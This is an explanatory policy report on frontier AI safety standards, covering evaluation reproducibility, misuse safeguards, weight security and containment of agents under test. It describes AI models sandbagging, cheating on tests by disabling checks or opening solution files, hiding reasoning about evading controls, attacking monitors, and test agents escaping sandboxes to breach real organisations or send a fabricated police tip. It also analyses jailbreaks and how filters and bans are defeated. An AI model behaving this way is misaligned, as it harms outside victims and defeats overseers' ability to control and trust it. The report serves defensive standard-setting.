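Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what a reader would need to check different safety claims. If a developer announces that outside testers found no uplift above its threshold, it should provide the test protocol, the threshold with the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set. They judge that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but a testing standard could adopt most of it.

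Publishing everything would sometimes help people who intend harm, so they propose three levels of disclosure. Developers publish whatever is safe. They give riskier material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary that explains why material was omitted. If even confidential review is impossible, the developer may still mention a test's result but may not use it to claim that the model is below a threshold or fit for release.

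That last restriction could be severe for chemical and biological tests, which are the most likely to contain material that a developer won't show anyone. CAISSI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, so a government evaluator could examine material that a conference panel could not. But the public would still need to learn the conclusion. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. A standard should therefore require government evaluators, as well as companies, to publish a summary.

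### NIST's guidance and the EU code

American guidance on these points is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests that a computer runs and scores, with guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the International Network still cited the draft in its own guidance in July. NIST presents the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective.

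The International Network built on this draft. Its document gives concrete instructions on tasks, versions, elicitation and records, but leaves out studies of human uplift, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions with tools. An evaluator could follow all of it and still lack a comparison group and a rule for what a bad result should lead to, both of which are needed to turn a score into a decision about release.

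On 24 November, NIST's CAISSI released a first draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and Article 55 refers to standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. According to the International Network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the chemists' model, internal validity means that a low score comes from a lack of ability rather than a broken marking program. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, when a novice is working at a bench. Reproducibility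 means that a second tester can get about the same result.

The two approaches are reasonably compatible. NIST's draft describes how to carry out a test, while these requirements of the code describe qualities that the result should have. A developer could use the American practices as evidence that it meets the European requirements. But a requirement of external validity doesn't by itself specify how many novices to recruit or which models the comparison group may use. A later standard could usefully set those details.

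### Why a test can mislead

Some tests contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, found problems for which the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Such faults make a model look weaker than it is, which in a test of weapons knowledge could lead an evaluator to judge a dangerous model safe. A standard could require a second expert to solve every task before its first use, and the evaluator to read the records of failed attempts to find correct answers marked wrong. If someone later finds a faulty task, the evaluator should withdraw it and recalculate earlier scores.

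Leaks and cheating inflate scores. A model may have seen the questions during training. In tests with tools, it may search for the answers online, disable the check that would fail it, or open a solution file left there by mistake. A standard can require evaluators to keep questions private, switch off internet access unless the task needs it, and check the records of test runs for shortcuts. An isolated test environment also protects outsiders if a model attacks systems that aren't part of the test. NIST recommends sharing the records so that others can look for cheating, and suggests that test developers could release solutions only on request.

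In July 2026, NIST also began evaluating models on data sets that their developers never see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. These evaluations do not test for dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement would suit such tests.

Models increasingly recognise tests and, as Bengio and colleagues found, can then change their behaviour. A model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can remove obvious cues, such as a note in the instructions that the answers will be marked, and run the same task in an artificial and a realistic form to see whether the scores differ. They can also report every case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the International Network describes measuring this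 as an open line of research. Until someone finds a method, the best available rule is that if a model has shown signs of recognising tests, a low score should count as inconclusive and should not by itself justify release.

Tasks can also be too short or too easy. When most leading models get nearly everything right, the test no longer shows which is more capable or how capable they are. A standard could require some tasks that no current model can complete and some that take a skilled person days or weeks. It could also tell evaluators to treat a near-perfect score as a lower bound on ability. Long tasks cost more, however, so an evaluator can run fewer of them, and the upper bound of 3/*n* on the success rate rises. If a model fails all 30 week-long tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be 10 per cent.

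Short tests can overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether a person or the model does the work. Biology benchmarks consist largely of knowledge questions and short computer tasks, and the leading models did well on them before the laboratory trial began. The novices who used those models did not do correspondingly well with pipettes and living cells, so the benchmarks probably overstated how much the models help with physical work. When a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, its success doesn't depend on a novice's skill, but it may depend on keeping a plan going for days, an ability that a short test could miss entirely. The length of the test tasks should therefore depend on the threat scenario.

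Laboratory trials can't be the basis for each release decision either, because they take too long. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and frontier developers release new models faster than that. A workable standard would require quick tests for every major version and a laboratory trial at fixed intervals to check their predictions. If a new model scored well above the models used in the latest trial, the developer would have to assume the trial no longer applied and tighten its safeguards until the next one.

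## Safeguards that developers can apply against misuse

When tests suggest that the chemists' model could help a poisoner, or cannot rule it out, the developer can reduce the danger by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model, training it to refuse harmful requests, checking inputs and outputs, and controlling who gets access. The most detailed official guidance on these choices is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It covers only deliberate misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children, and leaves accidents to other documents.

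### NIST AI 800-1

The guideline has seven objectives. For each, NIST suggests practices and lists the documents that would show whether a developer had followed them.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the risk | Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models, describe who might misuse it and how, and estimate likelihood and impact. | The models used for comparison, a list of threat profiles and a risk assessment for each |
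| 2. Plan | Match each expected dangerous ability to safeguards, and budget time and staff for them. | The criteria for choosing safeguards, the argument that they are adequate, and the steps to take if they turn out not to be |
| 3. Protect the model | Where theft would add to the risk, secure the model before relying on its secrecy. | A summary of security measures and of the evidence on the risk of theft |
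| 4. Measure | Test the model's abilities and have a red team attack its safeguards. | Tasks, results and repeatable methods, plus the red team's goal, skills, access, time and success |
| 5. Mitigate | Apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, assess what risk remains, and change or delay the release if it is too high. | The safeguards, the evidence that they work and the reasons for the release decision |
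| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse, prepare for incidents, and protect and reward people who report flaws. | A summary of monitoring, an incident plan, a disclosure policy and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers |
| 7. Disclose | Publish regular reports, share methods with other organisations and report misuse. | The public report, a list of who receives further information, and a description of incident reporting |

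Most of the work under the first two objectives comes before training. The developer of the chemists' model would study what comparable models can do and how people have misused them. It would then write threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, and which of those tasks the model would help with. The developer should count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, and should allow for existing barriers, such as controls on the chemicals themselves.

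Under the fourth objective, NIST recommends giving the red team a specific goal, an incentive to reach it, and at least as much information about the model as a real attacker would have. Because a criminal may have months to work and the red team only two weeks, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or splitting a hard task into easier pieces. The fifth objective adds a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release. NIST recommends a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks but gives no figure.

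AI 800-1 sets no pass mark, so a developer could keep all these records and still have weak safeguards. Developers decide which practices are appropriate, and may substitute alternatives if they explain why the alternatives work at least as well. SIIA, a software industry association, wanted the first draft to label practices "aspirational" wherever technical guidance was missing. The second draft has a milder footnote saying that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve in full.

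NIST appears not to have finished the document. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed newer publications on automated tests, statistics and monitoring after release, and announced further guidelines, but left out AI 800-1. The mandate on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* did not include it either as of November 2026. The draft also took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers can still follow the guideline and standards committees can borrow from it, but citing it as current US policy would be a mistake.

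### Minimum steps and proportionate ones

The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues covers much of the same material but organizes it by the four functions of NIST's general risk framework (govern, map, measure and manage). It also covers risks other than misuse, such as bias repeated across many products and loss of control over a system.

Unlike AI 800-1, the guidance by Barrett and colleagues designates certain steps as a minimum. One is to review all the others before deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release. Another is to assign responsibility to whichever organisation has the information or the ability to act. The developer of the chemists' model would then be responsible for poor refusal training, and the deployer for a customer whose identity only the deployer could check. The guidance also recommends recording which safeguards the developer considered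 and the reasons for its choices. This record is more useful to an auditor than a list of the safeguards in place, because the auditor can ask why the developer rejected an inexpensive filter, for example.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford had a different complaint about NIST's first draft of 2024. In their comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they argued that developers could not tell whether the guideline applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models had the size and training method in NIST's definition, but that few if any posed a serious risk at the time.

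One proposal was to expect more from developers of the most capable models, using 10^26 training operations as an imperfect dividing line. Developers below the line could write fewer and simpler threat profiles. Those above it would also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear energy and aviation industries already use safety cases. In a safety case, developers must explain why their measures are sufficient, not just list the steps they completed.

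The definition in the second draft still has no such line. Instead, NIST says that implementation may vary with the developer's size and resources. That is reasonable for paperwork, but size is a poor guide to the safeguards a developer needs, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

Schuett and colleagues also opposed deciding on releases by comparing estimated risk with a maximum acceptable risk, because the estimates are too unreliable. They preferred the capability thresholds used in company safety frameworks, which evaluators can check more reliably. The second draft partly follows this approach by matching capabilities to safeguards, but the final decision still depends on whether the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance.

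### Removing hazardous training data

Before training a model, developers can screen the training text and remove documents on dangerous subjects, such as making toxic agents, so that the model doesn't learn this information and can't repeat it. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase such knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. For some of the models, an automatic system first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. This filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models scored much lower on proxy tests of hazardous biology knowledge and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated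 tasks.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had generally not held up beyond a few dozen steps.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Data removal therefore gives little protection if a chemistry assistant can search the internet and find the removed information. A larger model might also infer some of that information from general science, and tests on small models can't show whether it would.

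Filtering doesn't cause models to wrongly refuse requests, because it doesn't teach them to refuse. Instead, it removes some knowledge that people such as vaccine researchers need. Good scores on unrelated tasks don't rule out this loss. Filtering is also less promising against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

### Training the model to refuse

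In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and rewards it for responding the same way. The method adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model and works well against people who ask directly and give up easily.

Refusal training works badly against people who keep trying jailbreaks, and NIST describes safeguards as often "brittle". Customers who train the model further on their own data can also weaken its refusals, sometimes without meaning to. Stricter training stops more attacks, but it also leads the model to refuse more chemists with legitimate requests, because its refusals depend mainly on wording. For severe risks, a standard should require other safeguards in addition to refusal training.

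### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that examines a user's request or the main model's answer and blocks prohibited material. An attacker has to get past both the main model and the filter. The developer can update the filter within days, without retraining the main model. Filters fail when an attacker disguises the content or splits it across requests that each look harmless.

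In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe how they built filters of this kind. They wrote rules in ordinary language about permitted and prohibited content, had language models generate examples from those rules, and trained input and output filters on the examples. Participants in a reward programme then spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking, without success, for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to most of a set of prohibited questions.

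That version refused too many harmless requests and required too much computation. The researchers built an improved one and tested it on 10,000 artificial attacks, of which 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without the filters. The improved filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

The two sets of results come from different versions of the system. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the version that needed more computing power, whereas the low refusal rate belongs to the later version, which Anthropic tested automatically. When Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was also testing its own product. NIST's centre has since built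 a system that keeps adapting its attacks to a model, and NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand adaptive attackers. The 4.4 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that filters make attacks harder than of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

A later Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a lightweight filter and using a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on ordinary traffic.

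For a service with 10 million requests a day, an extra 0.38 per cent means 38,000 more refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05 per cent means 5,000. Nearly all of them would be mistakes if nearly all users are honest. The average rate also doesn't show which users are refused. People who ask for recipes or help with letters would rarely notice the filter, but it might block toxicologists every day. A performance standard should therefore measure wrongful refusals on legitimate requests from the affected profession as well as on general traffic.

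### Identity checks, monitoring and bans

The developer can avoid some of these refusals by finding out who is asking. It might block detailed questions about how to synthesize toxic substances from the general public but allow them from laboratories whose staff and purpose it has checked. NIST suggests limiting high-risk functions to users who are less likely to misuse them and to settings that are easier to monitor.

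A user who passes a check can still turn malicious later, and criminals can steal an account or set up a fake company. Checks also favour established institutions over students and independent researchers with equally honest purposes. If developers require checks for only a few functions, most users keep their privacy and developers can examine the remaining applicants more carefully.

Account monitoring can reveal misuse that a filter misses because it looks at behaviour over time. For example, five requests that each look innocent may together describe a weapon. But honest users far outnumber attackers, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 10 of a million accounts belong to people planning serious harm, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags about 1,009 accounts, of which 1,000 are innocent. Banning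 these accounts automatically would do far more harm to honest users than to attackers. Having a person review each one for ten minutes would take about 168 hours.

NIST recommends this kind of tiered detection, in which automatic methods that use few resources come first and people then confirm the results. Tiering is also better for privacy because employees read fewer conversations. Schuett and colleagues point out that agents can change their surroundings and work with other agents, so misuse may not show in any one agent's output. They suggest monitoring the effects of an agent's actions as well as the text of its conversations.

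### Five answers before a ban

A calculation shows how filters and bans work together. Suppose someone needs five harmful answers, and each query has a probability *p* of producing one and a probability *d* of getting the person banned. If neither happens, the person tries again.

Queries with neither result cost only time, so they can be ignored. Among the rest, the share that produces an answer is *p*/(*p* + *d*). The person needs five of these in a row, because the first ban ends the attempt:

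P(five answers before a ban) = (*p*/(*p* + *d*))^5

If *p* and *d* are both 0.05, the probability is (1/2)^5, or 3.1 per cent. If better monitoring raises *d* to 0.20, the probability falls to (1/5)^5, or 0.03 per cent. If the developer never bans anyone, a filter that stops 95 per cent of harmful requests only delays a patient person, who always succeeds eventually, after 100 queries on average.

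The result depends only on the ratio of *p* to *d*. Cutting *p* to 0.0125 while *d* stays at 0.05 also gives 0.03 per cent. A developer can therefore choose between a better filter and better monitoring depending on which harms fewer honest users.

New accounts undermine this protection, because a ban doesn't take away the answers a person has already written down. With *p* and *d* both at 0.05, someone with five accounts has a 50 per cent chance of collecting all five answers, and someone with ten has a 91 per cent chance. Raising *d* to 0.20 reduces the chance with ten accounts to 13 per cent, but someone with 20 accounts still has a 54 per cent chance. The protection from bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, and identity checks make that harder. A banned person can also move to a competitor's model, which is a reason for developers to share verified reports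 of misuse, as NIST recommends.

The formula also assumes that queries are independent, but real ones are not, because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again. In the extreme case, the first success guarantees the other four without any further risk of a ban. The probability of all five succeeding is then *p*/(*p* + *d*), which is 50 per cent where the formula gave 3.1 per cent, and 20 per cent where it gave 0.03 per cent. This is why red teams look for universal jailbreaks and not just single harmful answers.

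Dependence can also help the developer. If monitoring becomes stricter after each harmful answer, so that *d* rises from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the chance of getting all five answers is about 0.14 per cent. The ban also has to come quickly, because a reviewer who reads flagged conversations the next morning won't stop someone who collects five answers in an hour.

A standard should measure how many attacks a filter blocks, but also how often misuse leads to a ban, how long the ban takes, what a new account costs and whether one successful method works repeatedly. Even a low probability of success should be considered alongside the number of people trying. At 3.1 per cent, about 31 of 1,000 independent attackers with one account each would succeed.

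### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives access first to a small group and then to more people as evidence comes in. Cybersecurity professionals might get a model early to repair the flaws it finds before criminals can use it to look for them. The developer also learns how people use the model early enough to strengthen a filter or withdraw access.

In a staged release, a small, carefully chosen group of testers may not behave like the public. Misuse attempted by only one user in a million will probably not occur among 5,000 testers. A timetable can also become a promise to customers, leading the developer to widen access because the date has come. As with test thresholds, the developer should decide beforehand which findings would stop the next stage.

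### Open-weight models

Staged release matters most when the last stage is publishing the model's parameters, because the developer can't take them back. Most other safeguards depend on the developer running the model.

| Safeguard | What happens after download |
|---|---|
| Removal of hazardous data | The gap in the model's knowledge remains, but users can fill it through further training or a search tool. |
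| Refusal training | The refusals remain at first, but users can remove them through further training. |
| Filters | They work only if the user chooses to run them. |
| Identity checks | They can cover the first download but not later copies. |
| Monitoring and bans | They end, except where a hosting company runs the model and applies its own. |
| Staged release | It can provide evidence beforehand, but the developer can't return to an earlier stage. |

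Schuett and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers need different treatment, and add that nobody can keep a published model from particular people, such as terrorists. They want these developers to consider alternatives to open release, assess the risks of a highly capable model more extensively, and not publish any model more capable than all existing ones.

The same researchers acknowledge that such limits would sacrifice some benefits of openness. Outsiders can study an open-weight model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and open release spreads control over the technology more widely. Supporters of openness can add that restricting a model does little good if a similar one is already available. NIST says its centre evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. U.S. or EU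 rules don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The reply is that existing models justify further releases only up to their own level of capability. A more capable model still adds risk, and many small additions can add up to a large increase, as the earlier calculation with successive releases showed. The recommendation not to publish a model more capable than all existing ones follows this logic. Existing models include closed ones, so open models would trail the closed frontier, and governments and defenders would have some time to learn what models at that level can do. The drawback is that the companies with closed models would keep their lead.

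Another argument against separate requirements is that rules should depend on risk, not on the method of release. AI 800-1 mostly takes this approach, with the same seven objectives for everyone. Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the parameters. The AI Alliance, which supports open AI development, commented on the first draft and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second.

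Even when the objectives are identical, a developer that publishes its model can't fully meet the sixth, because it can't monitor private use. As a partial substitute, NIST recommends that the developer keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions intended for harm. These measures can catch a public copy altered to remove its refusals, but not private use of the same copy.

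Both sides could accept a rule that evaluators must test a model in the form its users will control. For a hosted model, the evaluator would count the filters and bans as safeguards. For an open-weight model, the evaluator would switch off the filters and train the model further with the money and data that a plausible attacker would have. If the model still gave a novice little help with misuse, the developer could publish it under the same standard as other developers.

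NIST suggests offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its parameters. Because publication is permanent, it would still make sense to require this step for the most capable open-weight models. The requirement would delay researchers who need the parameters, perhaps by several months, but the developer could discover a dangerous ability while it was still possible to withdraw the model.

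## Protecting model weights and containing agents during training and testing

A developer that hosts its model controls it only as long as nobody steals the weights, the model's trained parameters. Someone who copies them can use the model as freely as an open-weight model, without the developer's filters, identity checks, monitoring or bans, and can train it to stop refusing requests.

Stealing a model also costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief with suitable hardware could generate 7.5 million words for less than $50.

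### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They used this work to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Example controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
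| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
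| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 works because model weights are much larger than the text a model sends out. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, the copy would take 185 days, yet the connection could still carry some 20,000 words of text every second. A public service needs more bandwidth. One that answers 10 million requests a day with 500 words each sends out about 30 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over that entire flow would need 67 days, during which no customer would get an answer. Hiding the theft in a tenth of the traffic would take almost two years. Compressing the weights would shorten these times,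 and the limit does not protect a second copy on a less secure machine.

Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. The experts generally agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their disagreement grew with each higher level. Opinions on defending against the strongest attackers ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough to thinking no system could seriously hinder them. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

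A non-profit task force has since begun to turn the top level into detailed requirements. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly expert people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their preliminary draft, which no standards body has approved, starts with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and specialised chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Developers would have to keep weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data. They would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted storage devices, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though their being acknowledged in the draft doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

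It is hard to say which level developers meet today. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". As RAND noted, company safety frameworks often describe the kind of attacker a model should be secured against, but outsiders can't tell from such a commitment whether the defences would hold.

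The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices collects recommendations from the industry body's member companies. These include giving people and programs only the access they need, requiring two or more administrators to act together on critical tasks, encrypting stored weights, watching for insider threats and rehearsing the response to a breach. RAND places most of these measures at SL3 or below. They are a sensible minimum, but a company that adopted only these would have little reason to expect protection from a determined state.

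Securing the weights does not protect the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of the methods that make a model capable are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. It lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting it.

### When the model is the insider

Most of these defences are designed for human attackers. An agent under test is already inside the developer's network, often has tools and credentials, and can keep trying things for days. Evaluators may have deliberately switched off its safeguards to test for dangerous capabilities, so the test environment has to contain it. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

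On 16 October 2026, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. According to the National Law Review, an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

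Suppose an agent built on the chemists' model orders a restricted chemical from a real supplier during a test. The order can be a control incident only if it was uninstructed, which the agencies define as directed by neither the operator nor an adversary. It is therefore not a control incident if the tester told the agent to place the order, or if the agent was following an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page. If a gateway had blocked an uninstructed order, it would probably be a near-miss.

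The definition distinguishes uninstructed actions from those caused by hidden instructions because the two need different fixes. If a hidden instruction caused the action, the developer looks for the attacker and screens what the agent reads. If the agent acted without instruction, there is no attacker to find, and the same model may do the same thing again in the next test. The definition's weakness is that investigators may not know the cause for days, so an operator should start responding before knowing whether the event qualifies.

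### The ten practices

The first two practices concern preparation. Practice 1 is to build technical controls. The agent gets only the information and tools its task requires, runs on machines the operator discards afterwards, and can reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should pay special attention to any way an agent could copy the weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. As The Vanguard USA reports, operators should attack their own controls before relying on them, but should use AI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Practice 2 is to prepare the organisation through drills, severity scores, a channel for outside warnings, independent auditors and a risk assessment. A run should start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied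 with the risk.

Practice 3, on detection, is to define what each agent may do and then monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Operators can also place decoys, called "canaries", in areas no agent should enter, so that any contact with them raises an alarm. Practice 4 is to protect the monitors themselves. Agents must not be able to alter the logs. Since a monitor may be an AI model, operators should also assume that an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitor.

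Practice 5 is to preserve evidence of an incident, including weights, logs and the actions that controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and operators should cross-check them with models from a different family. These steps matter because, as NIST had heard at a workshop in May, an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Practice 6 is to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke credentials and remove anything the agent left behind to regain access. Participants at the same workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that is also using other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

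Practice 7 covers recovery. The operator rebuilds from verified versions, checks that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and can replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the developer responded to an incident during training by penalising the model whenever its written reasoning mentioned getting past a control, the model might learn to stop mentioning it but still do it. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

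The last three practices cover reporting. Practice 8 is to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach others. Practice 9 is to meet any legal duty to inform government and then to share incidents and near-misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA. Practice 10 is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

### The incidents of 2026

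By October, the agencies had several recent failures to learn from. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), the agents exploited several software flaws, including one previously unknown, in a determined effort to complete the test.

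Practice 1 is the most relevant to this failure, since the agents should not have been able to reach the internet. But a list of approved addresses might not have contained agents that could find and exploit unknown flaws. Tests of hacking ability would be safer with no physical connection to the outside than with a filtered one. Practice 3 is also relevant, because a canary outside the test environment can show that agents have escaped even when nobody knew of the flaw they used.

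Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and, The Space Lab reports, found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. Practice 1's network controls should have blocked that connection, and Practice 2's risk assessment could have identified it.

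These cases are also hard to classify under the definition. Anthropic had directed its models to break into computers and had given them false information about which computers were real. One could argue that the models broke an implicit rule against attacking outsiders, since nobody had told them to attack those three organisations, or that they followed their instructions but attacked the wrong computers. If operators may choose the second reading, their counts of control incidents will omit some of the most harmful events.

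Other disclosures show how long victims can wait. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, gives three examples:

- An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.
- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

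Practice 3 is relevant to the first case and Practice 8 to the other two. Delay also destroys evidence, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim that learns of the incident on day 84 has six days to save them.

Meta also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents. The article counts roughly 30 accounts of such actions from the four companies between July and October, about half involving an outside party. Its author puts the true number at more than 80, but that is his own tally, and his firm works in the field.

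### Limits of the practices

The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies state that the practices are not legal or compliance guidance, although the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to use them as a measure of reasonable conduct. Another RAND study found that successful security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and chemicals combine requirements with capable institutions, verification and enforcement. The October document sets requirements but provides no way to enforce them.

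It also reached developers after the incidents, and most of its content adapts older guidance on computer security. This partly helps, because security teams already know how to isolate machines and keep logs. CISA had already recommended layered controls and adversarial testing for agents in May, according to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). Knowing these measures did not prevent the summer's breaches, so a longer list may not prevent future ones.

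TechRadar's author objects that the document addresses organisations running agents, although the victims were not running any. He also points out that its list of monitoring layers omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems, and that the definition leaves out hidden instructions from attackers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. The revision may fill some of these gaps.

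Nobody has published evidence that operators who follow the practices have fewer incidents, and such evidence is slow to collect because incidents are rare. Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If a developer then completes *n* runs without a breach, the 95 per cent upper bound on its breach rate is about 3/*n*. It would therefore need another 141,000 runs without a breach to show that its rate was below the old average, and 282,000 to show that it had halved. Even these figures assume that runs are independent, but one wrongly connected machine can compromise every test on it.

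Operators could learn more quickly by staging escapes. They could plant a known gap in a sealed test environment, let an agent find it, and record whether the monitors noticed, how long the shutdown took and whether other agents had already copied the method. Replaying past incidents, as Practice 7 suggests, takes less work, but controls tuned to catch last summer's agents may miss an agent that takes a different route. A standard could require both and have developers publish the share of staged escapes that their controls stopped, without describing the gaps.

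## What deployers and users should do, and what developers must tell them

The ten practices come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which mentions only briefly that they may also apply to deployers. But once an agent is part of a product, the developer no longer sees most of the relevant facts, such as which tools the deployer has connected and what the user's work is for.

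### One assistant, from developer to chemist

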